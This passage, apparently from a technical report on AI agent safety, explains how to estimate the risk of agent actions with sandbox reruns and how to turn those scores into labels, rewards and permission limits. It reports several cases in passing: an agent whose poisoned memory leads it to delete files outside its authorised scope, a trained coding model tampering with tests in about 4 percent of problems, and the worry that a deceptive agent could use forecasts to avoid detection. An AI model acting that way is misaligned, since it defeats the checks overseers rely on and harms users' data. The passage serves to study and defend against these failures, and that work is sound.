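The live outcomes need a more thorough harm check than the reruns had, because the same check would miss the same kinds of harm in both. For a deletion, someone could ask the users a month later whether anything was missing. The sample also lacks complete outcomes for commands that users stopped halfway, and if the developer already blocks every action scored above 10 percent, the top band has no live outcomes. Logs from before the blocking began can fill that band for common, tolerable harms. For rare disasters, the developer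 has to rely on tests of the sandbox's parts, as Waymo did on its test track.

Calibration shows that the scores are wrong but not why. Paired reruns help with that. The developer saves a snapshot at a random point in a live episode, lets the live episode go on, and starts one rerun from the snapshot with the same model and server setup. Suppose that 1,000 such pairs (also invented) end as follows:

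| | Rerun ends in harm | Rerun ends without harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Live episode ends in harm** | 90 | 24 |
| **Live episode ends without harm** | 8 | 878 |

The live harm rate is 11.4 percent and the rerun rate is 9.8 percent, so reruns understate harm by 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.7. Some pairs would disagree even with perfect restoration, because the agent's choices vary, but those disagreements should split about evenly. Here, 24 pairs had harm only in the live run and 8 had harm only in the rerun.

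Zhao and colleagues caution that paired runs measure only the net gap, because errors at different starting points can cancel out. For example, reruns might overstate the risk of deletions and understate the risk of emails by the same amount, and the overall rates would still match. The developer should therefore compare the pairs separately for each type of action. If the gap appears only for emails, the developer should first inspect the stand-in for the mail server.

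The comparison also goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept changing its system prompts and other settings. A developer who changes the agent's model, instructions or tools should repeat the live comparison rather than rely on the old one.

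## How many reruns are needed, and how can the cost be cut?

Even if a sandbox reproduced live episodes perfectly, a risk estimate from 50 reruns would contain random error. We can calculate the likely size of this error in advance. A few hundred reruns are enough to estimate a risk of 20 percent, but estimating a risk of 0.1 percent with the same relative precision takes about 100,000.

### The size of the error

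Suppose each of n independent reruns ends in harm with probability p. A single result is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging n results divides the variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true risk:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a true probability of p = 0.2 and n = 50 reruns, the standard error of the estimate is 0.057, so about two estimates in three will fall between 0.14 and 0.26. Halving the standard error takes four times as many reruns.

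An error of 0.057 would be useless for a risk of 0.001. For rare harms it makes more sense to fix the relative standard error r, which is the standard error divided by p:

n = (1 − p)/(p × r²)

For r = 0.1, the formula gives 400 reruns at a risk of 20 percent, 9,900 at 1 percent and 99,900 at 0.1 percent. In the last two cases the developer sees about 100 harms, so a useful rule of thumb is that the estimate needs about 100 harms. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate that a one-in-a-billion event needs about 10¹¹ reruns.

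Often the developer only wants to show that a risk is below some limit. If the risk is p, the chance of n harmless reruns in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest risk that n harmless reruns still allow at 95 percent confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 50 harmless reruns, the risk could therefore still be as high as 5.8 percent. (The 7 percent quoted earlier for the same result came from a two-sided interval.) Ruling out a risk above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 reruns if all are harmless, and about 4,700 if one is harmful. An action with a true risk of 0.01 percent, a tenth of the limit, has a 26 percent chance of causing harm at least once in 3,000 reruns. The harm check also has to be nearly perfect, since the 2 percent false alarm rate from the earlier example would produce about 60 false alarms in 3,000 harmless reruns.

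These formulas assume independent reruns. Twenty continuations from one perturbed copy aren't independent, because they share its hidden contents. With C copies and M continuations from each,

variance = (variance of the risk between copies)/C + (average variance within a copy)/(C × M)

In the old_exports example with a recycle bin, a fifth of the copies have a risk of 0.70 and the rest have none. Running 20 continuations in each of 50 copies gives a standard error of 0.040, while running one continuation in each of 1,000 copies gives 0.011. Both take 1,000 reruns, but the 50-copy estimate is only as precise as one from about 75 independent reruns. Once a developer has a way to fill folders automatically, it is usually better to run one continuation in each of many copies.

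### Why the gravest actions are the hardest to score

The two invented actions described earlier have the same expected loss of $10, but one has a 20 percent chance of losing $50 and the other has a 0.1 percent chance of losing $10,000. Measuring the expected loss to within 10 percent takes 400 reruns for the first action and 99,900 for the second. If the developer reruns the second action only 50 times, there is a 95 percent chance of seeing no harm and scoring the loss at $0. In nearly all other cases, harm occurs in one of the 50 reruns, and the estimated loss is $200, which is 20 times the true value.

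Disasters are usually rare because developers and users have already stopped the common ones, so a fixed number of reruns per action gives the worst information about the actions that matter most.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, called the general problem "low probability estimation". They point out that when the true probability is far below 1/n, the average of n samples is almost always 0, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. They studied the probability that a model's most likely next token on a random input is a particular token. An agent's deletion of a database is a much messier event, but the remedies start from the same idea of concentrating reruns where harm is more likely.

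### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the developer makes harm more common in the reruns than it is in reality, then gives each harmful rerun less weight to compensate. Let p(run) be the probability of a complete run under real conditions and q(run) its probability under the altered ones. Then

estimated risk = (1/N) × Σᵢ [p(runᵢ)/q(runᵢ)] × harmᵢ

If a run is 500 times as common under the altered conditions as under real ones, it gets a weight of 1/500, which makes the estimate correct on average. This works only if every harmful run that could happen under real conditions can also happen under the altered ones.

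Suppose one in 1,000 folders like old_exports feeds a payroll job, and deleting such a folder stops the payroll 70 percent of the time. The true risk is 0.0007. The developer builds 1,000 copies and connects the folder to a payroll job in half of them. About 350 reruns end in harm, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 350 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0007. Its relative standard error is about 4 percent. If the copies included payroll jobs only at their real frequency, the same precision would take about 770,000 reruns.

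The weakness is in the other half of the copies, which each have a weight of about 2. A single harm among them, from a cause the developer hadn't considered, would nearly quadruple the estimate. If one such folder in 5,000 leads to a harm of this kind, about nine batches in ten will miss it and give estimates that look reassuringly stable but are too low.

A developer can also alter the agent's model so that it makes dangerous choices more often. The weight is then a product over every token the model writes:

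weight = Π [p(token | what came before)/q(token | what came before)]

The probabilities of the tool results are the same under both models, so they cancel out. But small differences between the models multiply with each token. If the original model gives each token 1.01 times the probability that the altered one does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, and agents often write far more than 1,000 tokens.

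Yang and colleagues obtain the altered model by training a copy to produce the rare event, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They tested this on two small, old models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with events such as a particular token appearing anywhere in a 50-token text. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, they needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95 percent of the time, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Even counting the training, the method was more than 800 times as efficient.

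For less rare events, the training can take more compute than it saves. In Yang and colleagues' tests with three required tokens, plain sampling took less compute at probabilities of about one in 10,000 and above. Each altered model is also trained for only one prompt and one event, so scoring 10,000 different actions this way could mean training 10,000 models. Although agents motivated this work, all the tests were on text.

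Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead steer the model's internal activity towards unsafe answers. By Yang and colleagues' account, this cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They also tried a search guided by scores, from Dorman, Gillman and colleagues' *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), and found that it produced no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

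### Splitting

Splitting leaves the model and the environment alone and restarts runs from states that are already closer to harm. Suppose an agent can destroy live data only by first gaining write access to the database, then running a clean-up script there, and then ignoring a warning about missing backups. If each stage has a probability of 0.1 given the one before,

risk = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

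The developer starts n runs from the point just after the scored action and saves the state of each run that gains write access. The next n runs start from those saved states, and the share that run the script estimates the second probability. The third stage works the same way, and the risk estimate is the product of the three shares.

For independent estimates, the squared relative errors approximately add. With n runs per stage, each stage contributes (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × n) = 9/n, so the total for three stages is 27/n. A relative standard error of 10 percent requires 27/n = 0.01, which gives n = 2,700, or about 8,100 stage runs across the three stages. Plain sampling needs 99,900 runs for the same relative error.

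This figure depends on ideal conditions. Every route to harm must pass through all three stages in order, and the developer must know the stages in advance. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which applies splitting to communication networks, requires that a simulation can resume from a saved state with fresh, independent randomness each time. All the states saved at one stage must also be equally dangerous.

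Agents can easily break these conditions. An agent might find a password in a configuration file and edit the database without asking for access, and a count of runs that pass through all three stages would miss that run. The saved states can also differ in how likely they are to lead to the script. About 270 of the first 2,700 runs would gain write access, so each saved state has to be restarted ten times. Suppose a tenth of those states always lead to the script and the rest never do, perhaps because the agent has already decided. The ten restarts from each state then all give the same result, and the relative error of the final estimate doubles to 20 percent.

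*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) comes closest to applying this to agents. It bounds the probability that an agent completes a harmful campaign, using attempts that start from prepared milestone states. The bounds assume, without a test, that the agent would do no better in deployment than from those states. The paper lists ways this assumption could fail: the states may differ from those an agent reaches by itself, several attempts may share a hidden cause, and the agent may improve from one attempt to the next. The paper also excludes skipped milestones and omits the resources needed to reach each milestone.

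A developer who can't name the stages can group unfinished runs by how dangerous they look. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does this with half-written text. For example, if five of 100 unfinished runs look dangerous and each run has a weight of 0.01, the method continues 50 copies drawn from the five and 50 from the other 95. Each dangerous-looking copy gets a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001 and each of the others gets 0.95/50 = 0.019, so each group keeps its total probability.

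The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it noisier. One test used a story prompt that leads to a toxic ending in about 1.2 of every 100,000 cases. Grouping the early text by the model's internal activity and the later text by a toxicity score worked best, at 2.2 times the efficiency of plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient. Using a poor measure of closeness to failure can therefore be worse than using none. *SCARCE* (2026) argues that no natural numerical measure of this kind exists for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and learns one from data instead. Accidental deletions seem likely to lack a natural measure too.

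Liu, Didier and colleagues can reuse their runs if the definition of harm changes. If a developer later decides that broken links count as harm, the old runs still give an unbiased estimate, as long as their final states are still available to check. Importance sampling aimed at missing files may have skipped runs that broke links.

### Forecasting the worst cases

A developer may also want to know how bad the riskiest action in a much larger deployment will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate this from the riskiest cases in a small test. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

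score = −log(−log(elicitation probability))

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 tested queries, the riskiest 1 percent have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 0.1 percent at least 10⁻³. Moving from the riskiest 1 percent to the riskiest 0.1 percent shrinks the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that each further tenfold step shrinks it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2 percent.

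In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

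Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set and assumed that the kinds of query would be the same in deployment. The paper's "misaligned actions" are answers to two-option questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut the model down. Most of the probabilities could be calculated from the model's token probabilities, which takes little compute. When the team had to sample answers, they drew at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, which for an agent would mean at least a million episodes.

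### Stopping early, sharing conditions and filtering

Most actions don't need a precise score. If a developer only has to decide whether an action's risk is closer to 1 percent or 10 percent, the reruns can stop as soon as the answer is clear. In Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, each harmful rerun multiplies the evidence for 10 percent by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91. The evidence starts at 1, and the developer stops when it rises above 19 or falls below 1/19, which keeps the chance of each kind of error to about 5 percent. The developer can choose 1 percent if the first 31 reruns are all harmless, or 10 percent as soon as two of the first 19 are harmful.

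*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of samples fixed in advance, so checking it after every rerun and stopping when it looks good enough doesn't work. A confidence sequence is wider but stays valid whenever the developer stops. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) instead recommends a Bayesian rule that ends the test once the estimate is precise enough, provided that the test order is random and the model doesn't change along the way. If all the copies with valuable files ran first, for example, the test would stop too soon.

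Early stopping also distorts the score. If the true risk is 20 percent, someone who always stops at the second harm and divides two by the number of reruns will report 30 percent on average. The stopping point also depends on chance, so it may differ when the test is repeated, a drawback that *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) acknowledges. Early stopping is fine for a yes-or-no decision, but not for a score that someone will later average or rank.

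When comparing two actions, the developer can save reruns by testing both under the same conditions, with the same hidden files, simulated replies and network delays. Much of the luck then cancels out:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose erasing old_exports permanently has a risk of 0.20 and moving it to the recycle bin has a risk of 0.14. Measuring the difference of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 700 pairs of reruns if the two commands run in unrelated copies, but only about 140 if both run in the same copies. Using the same copies doesn't reduce the number of reruns when the safe default never causes harm, because its result is then the same in every copy. It also helps less in long continuations, where the two agents soon face different situations.

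The largest saving usually comes from not rerunning most actions. *CASEL* multiplies the estimated probability that a tool call is wrong by the severity of the consequences, rated from 0 to 1, and uses the result to choose how to handle the call. Small chances of disaster are the hardest to estimate, so it seems safer to send the kinds of action that could do the most harm to the sandbox, whatever their estimated risk.

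### What saving and restoring a sandbox costs

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) timed several methods while a coding agent explored different ways to fix bugs. The table gives the average times.

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, restart the agent and repeat its actions | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

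CubeSandbox and E2B save and restore a whole virtual machine. DeltaBox, which Dong and colleagues built, saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, which averaged about 0.005 percent of the files and 12 percent of the memory per step. DeltaBox can also fork a sandbox into up to 64 running copies, taking 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per copy. TClone forks 3.4 times as fast as the standard Linux tool for forking, according to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026).

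DeltaBox is fastest when a paused copy of the process is still in memory. A developer who scores last month's actions has to load snapshots from storage, which will be slower.

### A budget for 10,000 actions

The figures in the following budget are invented but meant to be plausible, except for the price of the filter, which comes from a published estimate for Cong and colleagues' auditor.

- The developer already has a snapshot from just before each action.
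- The filter costs $2.80 per thousand actions and flags 5 percent of them.
- An hour of sandbox time costs $0.10.
- Restoring a copy, rerunning the command and checking for harm takes 36 seconds, or $0.001.
- Half of the actions also need a continuation. This uses 100,000 tokens at $1 per million and brings the sandbox time to six minutes, so the whole rerun costs $0.11.
- There are 20 kinds of action. For each, someone spends ten hours at $100 an hour counting real cases and writing the code that builds perturbed copies.

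| Step | Reruns | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter all 10,000 actions | 0 | $28 |
| Rerun the 500 flagged actions in 50 copies each | 25,000 | $1,388 |
| Rerun 300 random unflagged actions in 50 copies each | 15,000 | $833 |
| Rerun the ten gravest actions in 3,000 copies each, all with continuations | 30,000 | $3,300 |
| Build the perturbed copies | 0 | $20,000 |
| Total | 70,000 | $25,549 |

Computation accounts for about $5,500. Without the filter, rerunning every action 50 times would cost about $27,750, and rerunning each 3,000 times would cost nearly $1.7 million. Staff time is the largest item, but the developer can reuse the code for later batches of actions.

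Restoring sandboxes faster saves little money. Even at 14.2 seconds each, 70,000 restores would take 276 sandbox hours and cost about $28. Speed matters much more in training, where expensive processors sit idle while sandboxes start. Dong and colleagues calculate that, with 16 or 64 parallel runs, DeltaBox would keep the processors busy 95 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 66 to 67 percent for E2B and 47 to 57 percent for CubeSandbox.

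For this money, the developer gets a usable score for common harms and a loose upper limit on the risk of rare ones. A flagged action that causes no harm in its 50 reruns could still have a risk of up to 5.8 percent. If none of the 300 unflagged actions proves dangerous, up to 1 percent of the 9,500 that the filter passed, or 95 actions, could still be dangerous at 95 percent confidence. That limit covers only dangers that 50 reruns would reveal. Fifty reruns would almost certainly expose an action with a 20 percent risk, but they would miss one with a 1 percent risk about 60 percent of the time.

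## How does a risk score become a label, a reward or a permission decision?

A developer who has estimated that a deletion carried a 20 percent risk of harm can use that number to label the action, to reduce an agent's reward in training, or to decide whether to allow a similar action. Each use also requires knowing whether the agent had permission to act, which the developer can't learn from reruns.

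### Low risk is not permission

Whether an action is within the agent's mandate, meaning what the user or operator has authorized, does not determine whether it is dangerous.

| | Low risk of harm | High risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Within the mandate** | The user asks the agent to delete a temporary folder, and the agent deletes it. | The user asks the agent to move a live database to a new server, which could corrupt the data. |
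| **Outside the mandate** | While looking for an invoice, the agent reads a colleague's private letter and tells nobody. | The user has forbidden deletions, and the agent deletes old_exports without looking inside. |

A rule based on risk alone would accept reading the letter and might reject the database move, even though the user asked for the move. The developer could count reading private letters as a harm, but the harm check would then have to establish whether the colleague had shared the letter, so it would still depend on authorization.

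A rule based on authorization alone handles both of those cases correctly, but it treats reading the letter and deleting the folder as equally bad. It also ignores how the agent carries out an authorized task. Suppose the database move has a 5 percent chance of losing data if the agent doesn't make a backup first, and a 0.1 percent chance if it does (both figures are invented). The user authorized the move either way, so the rule gives both versions the same label.

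It seems better to use authorization to determine whether the agent committed a violation, and risk to determine how severe it was. Reading the letter is then a minor violation and the forbidden deletion a serious one. An agent can also exceed its authorization during an authorized task by taking avoidable risks. Someone who asks for a database move presumably accepts the 0.1 percent risk that remains with a backup, but not the 5 percent risk without one, unless they have said to skip the backup. Similarly, a request to free some disk space permits the agent to delete junk, but arguably not a folder whose contents it hasn't checked.

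Someone still has to interpret the instructions, and an agent's own notes can be a poor guide to them. *ExpGuard* describes an agent whose memory contains an unverified claim that routine clean-up means emptying the whole workspace. When a later user asks it to remove only temporary files and keep the project files, the agent deletes files outside the authorized scope. It keeps those files if the memory is replaced with a neutral version. A grader should therefore compare the action with the user's request, not with the agent's beliefs about clean-up.

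### Labels

To turn a risk score into a yes-or-no label, the developer needs a threshold. Suppose the developer reruns each action in 20 perturbed copies and labels it reckless if at least two reruns cause harm, which is an estimated risk of at least 10 percent. A blind deletion with a true risk of 20 percent is not labeled reckless about 7 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent of the time if the label depends only on the single real outcome. A checked deletion with a risk of 0.1 percent is wrongly labeled reckless about once in 5,000 times.

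The threshold works badly for actions close to it. An action with a 9 percent risk gets the "reckless" label 55 percent of the time, and one with an 11 percent risk gets it 66 percent of the time. The label also erases the difference between a 20 percent risk and a near certainty. A developer can avoid both problems by keeping the probability as a soft label and training a classifier to predict it, with the loss

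loss = −q × log p − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

Here q is the soft label and p is the classifier's prediction. The loss is smallest when p equals q, so training on a soft label of 0.20 moves the prediction toward 0.20. Training on real outcomes would eventually lead to the same prediction, because a fifth of such deletions have the label 1 and the rest have 0. With soft labels, the classifier needs fewer examples, which matters most for kinds of action that rarely appear in the logs.

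*ExpGuard* makes yes-or-no labels from pairs of replays, one with the original stored record and one with a neutralized version. Each record gets two labels. The attack label is positive if an attack succeeds only with the original record. The task label is positive if the agent completes its task only with the neutralized one. Separate labels make sense because a record can help an attacker without interfering with the user's task. A predictor trained on these labels then checks records before an agent uses them, and the system rewrites a record if the larger of its two predicted risks is too high.

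A label from one pair can be wrong by chance. Suppose an attack succeeds 30 percent of the time with either the original record or its neutralized version, so the record makes no difference. The attack will still succeed with the original and fail with the neutralized version in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent of pairs, producing a false positive each time. Averaging over repeated pairs, which the method permits, would reduce this error. The same applies when a developer labels a deletion by pairing it with a safe default.

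Developers also have to decide whether to count failed attempts as violations. If an agent tries to delete a forbidden folder but its account lacks permission, the user loses nothing, yet the agent has gone beyond its mandate. Developers can use completed violations to judge how well the agent and its safeguards work together, and attempted ones to judge what the agent might do if a safeguard failed.

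From their own accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have scored completed violations. OpenAI described its Codex problem as attempts at data-destroying actions, but it rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex according to whether the model reverted a simulated user's edits. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity evaluations counted cases where models gained access to real organizations' systems, so it left out any attempts that a password stopped. Neither company appears to have used reruns to estimate the probability of harm in this work.

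### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract a penalty for risk:

reward = task reward − severity × estimated risk

Suppose finishing the clean-up earns a reward of 1 and losing an only copy has a severity of 5. A blind deletion of old_exports earns 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0 on average. If the developer penalizes the real outcome instead of the risk, the agent earns 1 in four episodes out of five and −4 in the fifth, which also averages 0.

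Averaging over reruns makes the penalty less random. A single outcome has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while the mean of 20 independent reruns has a variance of 0.16/20 = 0.008. With a severity of 5, the typical random error in the penalty falls from 2 to about 0.45. The agent should therefore need fewer episodes to learn to avoid blind deletions, although its reward still has other sources of randomness. This works only if the reruns vary the folder's contents, because reruns from the exact snapshot would leave the variance at 0.16.

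An agent can learn the wrong behaviour from an accurate risk score if the severity is too low. Suppose that deleting blindly has a risk score of 0.2, and that checking the folder first takes a few extra tool calls, which reduce the reward by 0.05. With a severity of 5, checking earns 0.95 and deleting blindly earns 0. With a severity of 0.2, deleting blindly earns 0.96, so the agent learns to skip the check. Checking earns more only if the severity is above 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. If the severity is far too high, the agent may refuse useful work or ask the user about every file. Violations of the mandate also need their own fixed penalty, because otherwise reading the private letter doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

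Reinforcement learning researchers used estimated risk to decide which actions to allow before language models became agents. By about 2020, some were training robots with safety critics. A safety critic is a network that predicts, from the robot's observations and a proposed action, the probability that the robot will eventually fail, for example by falling over. If the action immediately causes a failure, the training target is 1. Otherwise, the target is the critic's prediction for the next step. The robot can then reject actions with a high predicted risk or hand control to a backup policy.

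A safety critic doesn't need reruns, because it averages over situations that look alike. If a fifth of unread folders contain the only copy of something, its predicted risk for deleting an unread folder should settle near 0.2. But it must first be trained on enough failures, and any error in its predictions feeds back into its training targets. For rare harms, reruns could supply better targets than waiting for real failures.

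### Training on contrasts between replayed actions

The closest published test of replayed actions as a training signal is about coding skill, not safety. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to fix bugs in software repositories. After each attempt, the method picks up to four steps where the model was unsure what to do, with a preference for steps that changed something. It restores the repository to its state just before each of these steps, has the model take a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The training signal for the original action is

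advantage = result of the original attempt − result of the replayed attempt

Each result is 1 if the final code passes hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't. In one case, the agent edited the right part of the program but made a typo in an error message, and the tests failed. A replay with a slightly different edit passed, so the original edit received −1 even though most of the attempt was sound.

The model trained with replays solved 41.7 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, compared with 36.4 percent for a model trained on the same number of original attempts without replays. The replays increased training time from 188 to 321 processor-hours. When the model without replays trained for as long as the model with replays, it reached 36.7 percent, so extra computation explains very little of the gain. Improvements were similar on two other benchmarks.

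Li and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came only from finding better attempts. They ran the same number of replays per attempt, replaced the original whenever a replay did better, and trained on the results as usual. With a smaller training budget, this scored 34.4 percent, compared with 36.2 percent for the contrast method and 33.3 percent without replays.

Further tests with the smaller budget measured how much the gain depends on replays that are accurate and take little compute. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences mean little.

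| Change to the replays | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 36.2% |
| Random errors in 5% of replayed steps | 35.6% |
| Random errors in 10% of replayed steps | 34.8% |
| Replays cost twice as much | 34.8% |
| Replays cost four times as much | 33.2% |
| No replays at all | 33.4% |

Training seems to tolerate some random error. But Li and colleagues introduced the errors by substituting outputs from recorded reruns of the same steps, which mostly adds noise, so their experiment doesn't show how training would cope with a biased sandbox. They had also excluded 7 to 9 percent of the candidate tasks because those tasks' tests gave inconsistent results even for a correct solution.

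The method optimizes task success, and replacing "passed the tests" with "caused no harm" would not make it a good safety method. Suppose the agent deletes old_exports without checking its contents and happens to cause no harm. In the replay it lists the folder for approval instead, which also does no harm. The contrast between the two results is zero, so the reckless deletion receives no penalty, as happens in four cases out of five. To correct this, the developer would have to replace the result of the original attempt with an average over perturbed copies.

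Better task performance also did little to keep the model within its mandate. The trained model tampered with the tests instead of fixing the bug in about 4.3 percent of all problems without replays and about 3.9 percent with them.

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of outcome labels and resampled risk labels for training safer agents. Such an experiment would train two copies of an agent with the same amount of computation, penalizing one based on real outcomes and the other based on risk estimated from reruns. It would then test both in new workspaces and measure reckless actions and completed tasks. For now, the argument for risk-based rewards relies on their lower variance and on results from coding.

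### Training on the aftermath

A rival proposal would teach agents about consequences instead of penalizing them for risk. Training episodes usually end when the agent finishes its task, before anyone discovers any damage, investigates it or restricts the agent's access. The proposal is to extend episodes beyond that point and reward the agent for accurately forecasting what happens next. An agent that has made many such forecasts might then consider consequences without being reminded.

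The idea is a response to incidents such as those in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, where models mostly mistook real systems for part of an exercise. Even a genuine simulation has real consequences, because developers may use the results to decide whether to release a model or what access to give it.

Good and bad endings would have to appear in training in realistic proportions. If every blind deletion in training led to a lost file and an investigation, the agent would learn to overestimate the risk, because most blind deletions do no damage. Continuations sampled from perturbed copies could supply good and bad endings at the right rates, so the proposal could use the same method as a risk score.

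But an agent can know what will happen without caring about it, and a deceptive agent could use better forecasts to avoid detection. The proposal seems to be untested. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that agents sometimes acted less safely when they could ask for predictions. This is a reason for caution, although those agents received the predictions during a task and had not trained on them.

### Permission decisions

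To decide whether an agent may act without asking the user, the system compares the proposed action's risk score with a limit. If asking costs c and the harm would cost L, asking is worthwhile when risk × L is greater than c, so the limit is c/L. If an interruption costs $2 and the file at risk is worth $200, the limit is 1 percent. For a database worth $200,000, the limit falls to 0.001 percent, which is far too low to check with a few hundred reruns. The system should stop any action outside the agent's mandate, whatever its score.

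This calculation assumes that the score is a real probability. If it only ranks actions, the developer can choose the limit from past results by a method called conformal calibration. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply it to agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Each step of a run gets a score between 0 and 1, based on signals such as weak retrieval or a tool error, and the scores combine into one for the whole run:

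run score = 1 − (1 − score of step 1) × (1 − score of step 2) × …

The system accepts a run if its score is no higher than a limit λ. Otherwise it abstains, tries again or asks a person. To set λ, the developer takes n past runs that auditors have marked as failures or successes, and chooses the highest λ for which

(accepted runs that failed + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. Suppose there are 999 past runs and the target is 5 percent (the counts are invented).

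| Limit λ | Runs accepted | Accepted runs that failed | (Failed + 1)/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 9 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 700 | 49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 850 | 99 | 10% |

The developer sets λ at 0.3. Under the method's assumptions, the chance that the system accepts the next run and the run fails is then at most 5 percent. This limit applies to failures as a share of all runs, including those the system stopped. Among accepted runs alone, 49 of 700 failed, or 7 percent. A system that accepted only one run in ten could meet the 5 percent target even if half of its accepted runs failed.

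The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but the system then has to stop more runs to meet the target, because a poor score doesn't separate safe runs from dangerous ones well. A single outcome per run is also enough for the guarantee, since good and bad luck largely cancel out across many runs. Rare disasters remain a problem because a target of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 audited runs, with no failures among the ones the system accepted.

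The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the past runs and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Steps within a run may depend on each other, but the runs as a whole must come from the same mix. A new model, a changed tool or a different group of users can break this assumption. Even when it holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all runs, so it can be met even if a handful of deletions among thousands of safe emails are dangerous. A developer who wants a guarantee for deletions has to calibrate on deletions separately.

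To allow for changes in conditions, Opoku and Banahene give more weight to past runs that resemble current ones and calculate a safety margin. They acknowledge that the result is no longer an exact guarantee. In one test, the median margin after such a change was 0.675, compared with a usual target of 0.08. A margin that wide guarantees almost nothing, even though the measured rate of accepted failures was only 0.003.

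The experiments support scoring the whole run, but doing so stops many more runs. In one test, where the right passage was made harder for the agent to find, a system calibrated only on the final answer's score accepted failures in 31.7 percent of runs. Scoring the whole run brought this close to zero, but the share of runs stopped rose from 45 to 69 percent. The failures were bad retrievals, tool errors and unsupported answers, so the results don't show how well the method would prevent harm.

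### A budget that shrinks with each risky action

A separate limit for each action doesn't stop an agent from taking many small risks that add up. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) therefore gives the agent a fixed risk budget. Its system, the Actuarial Action Interface, sorts every action into one of seven classes, each with its own safe default.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
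| Read-only | Viewing an order | The action itself |
| Additive write | Adding a database row | The action itself |
| Small payment | Issuing a coupon | The action itself |
| Reversible change | Updating a database row | Record what would change |
| Destructive change | Dropping a database table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Issuing a refund above a cap | Draft it for human approval |
| External commitment | Emailing a customer | Pass it to a person |

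Moving old_exports to a recycle bin would presumably count as a reversible change and erasing it as a destructive one. Before an action in the last four classes, the interface calculates a reserve, a cautious estimate of the extra loss compared with the safe default. If the remaining budget covers the reserve, the interface subtracts it and allows the action. Otherwise, it falls back on the safe default or asks a person. The interface doesn't restore the budget when an action turns out well, so a deletion that happens to do no harm still uses up its full reserve.

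Chen shows that total losses will stay within total reserves with a chosen probability, provided that each reserve is reliable enough. For 95 percent confidence over 100 actions, each reserve can be too small at most 0.05 percent of the time. Confirming that for one action would take about 6,000 reruns in which the loss never exceeded the reserve. Chen leaves testing whether reserves are reliable enough to later work.

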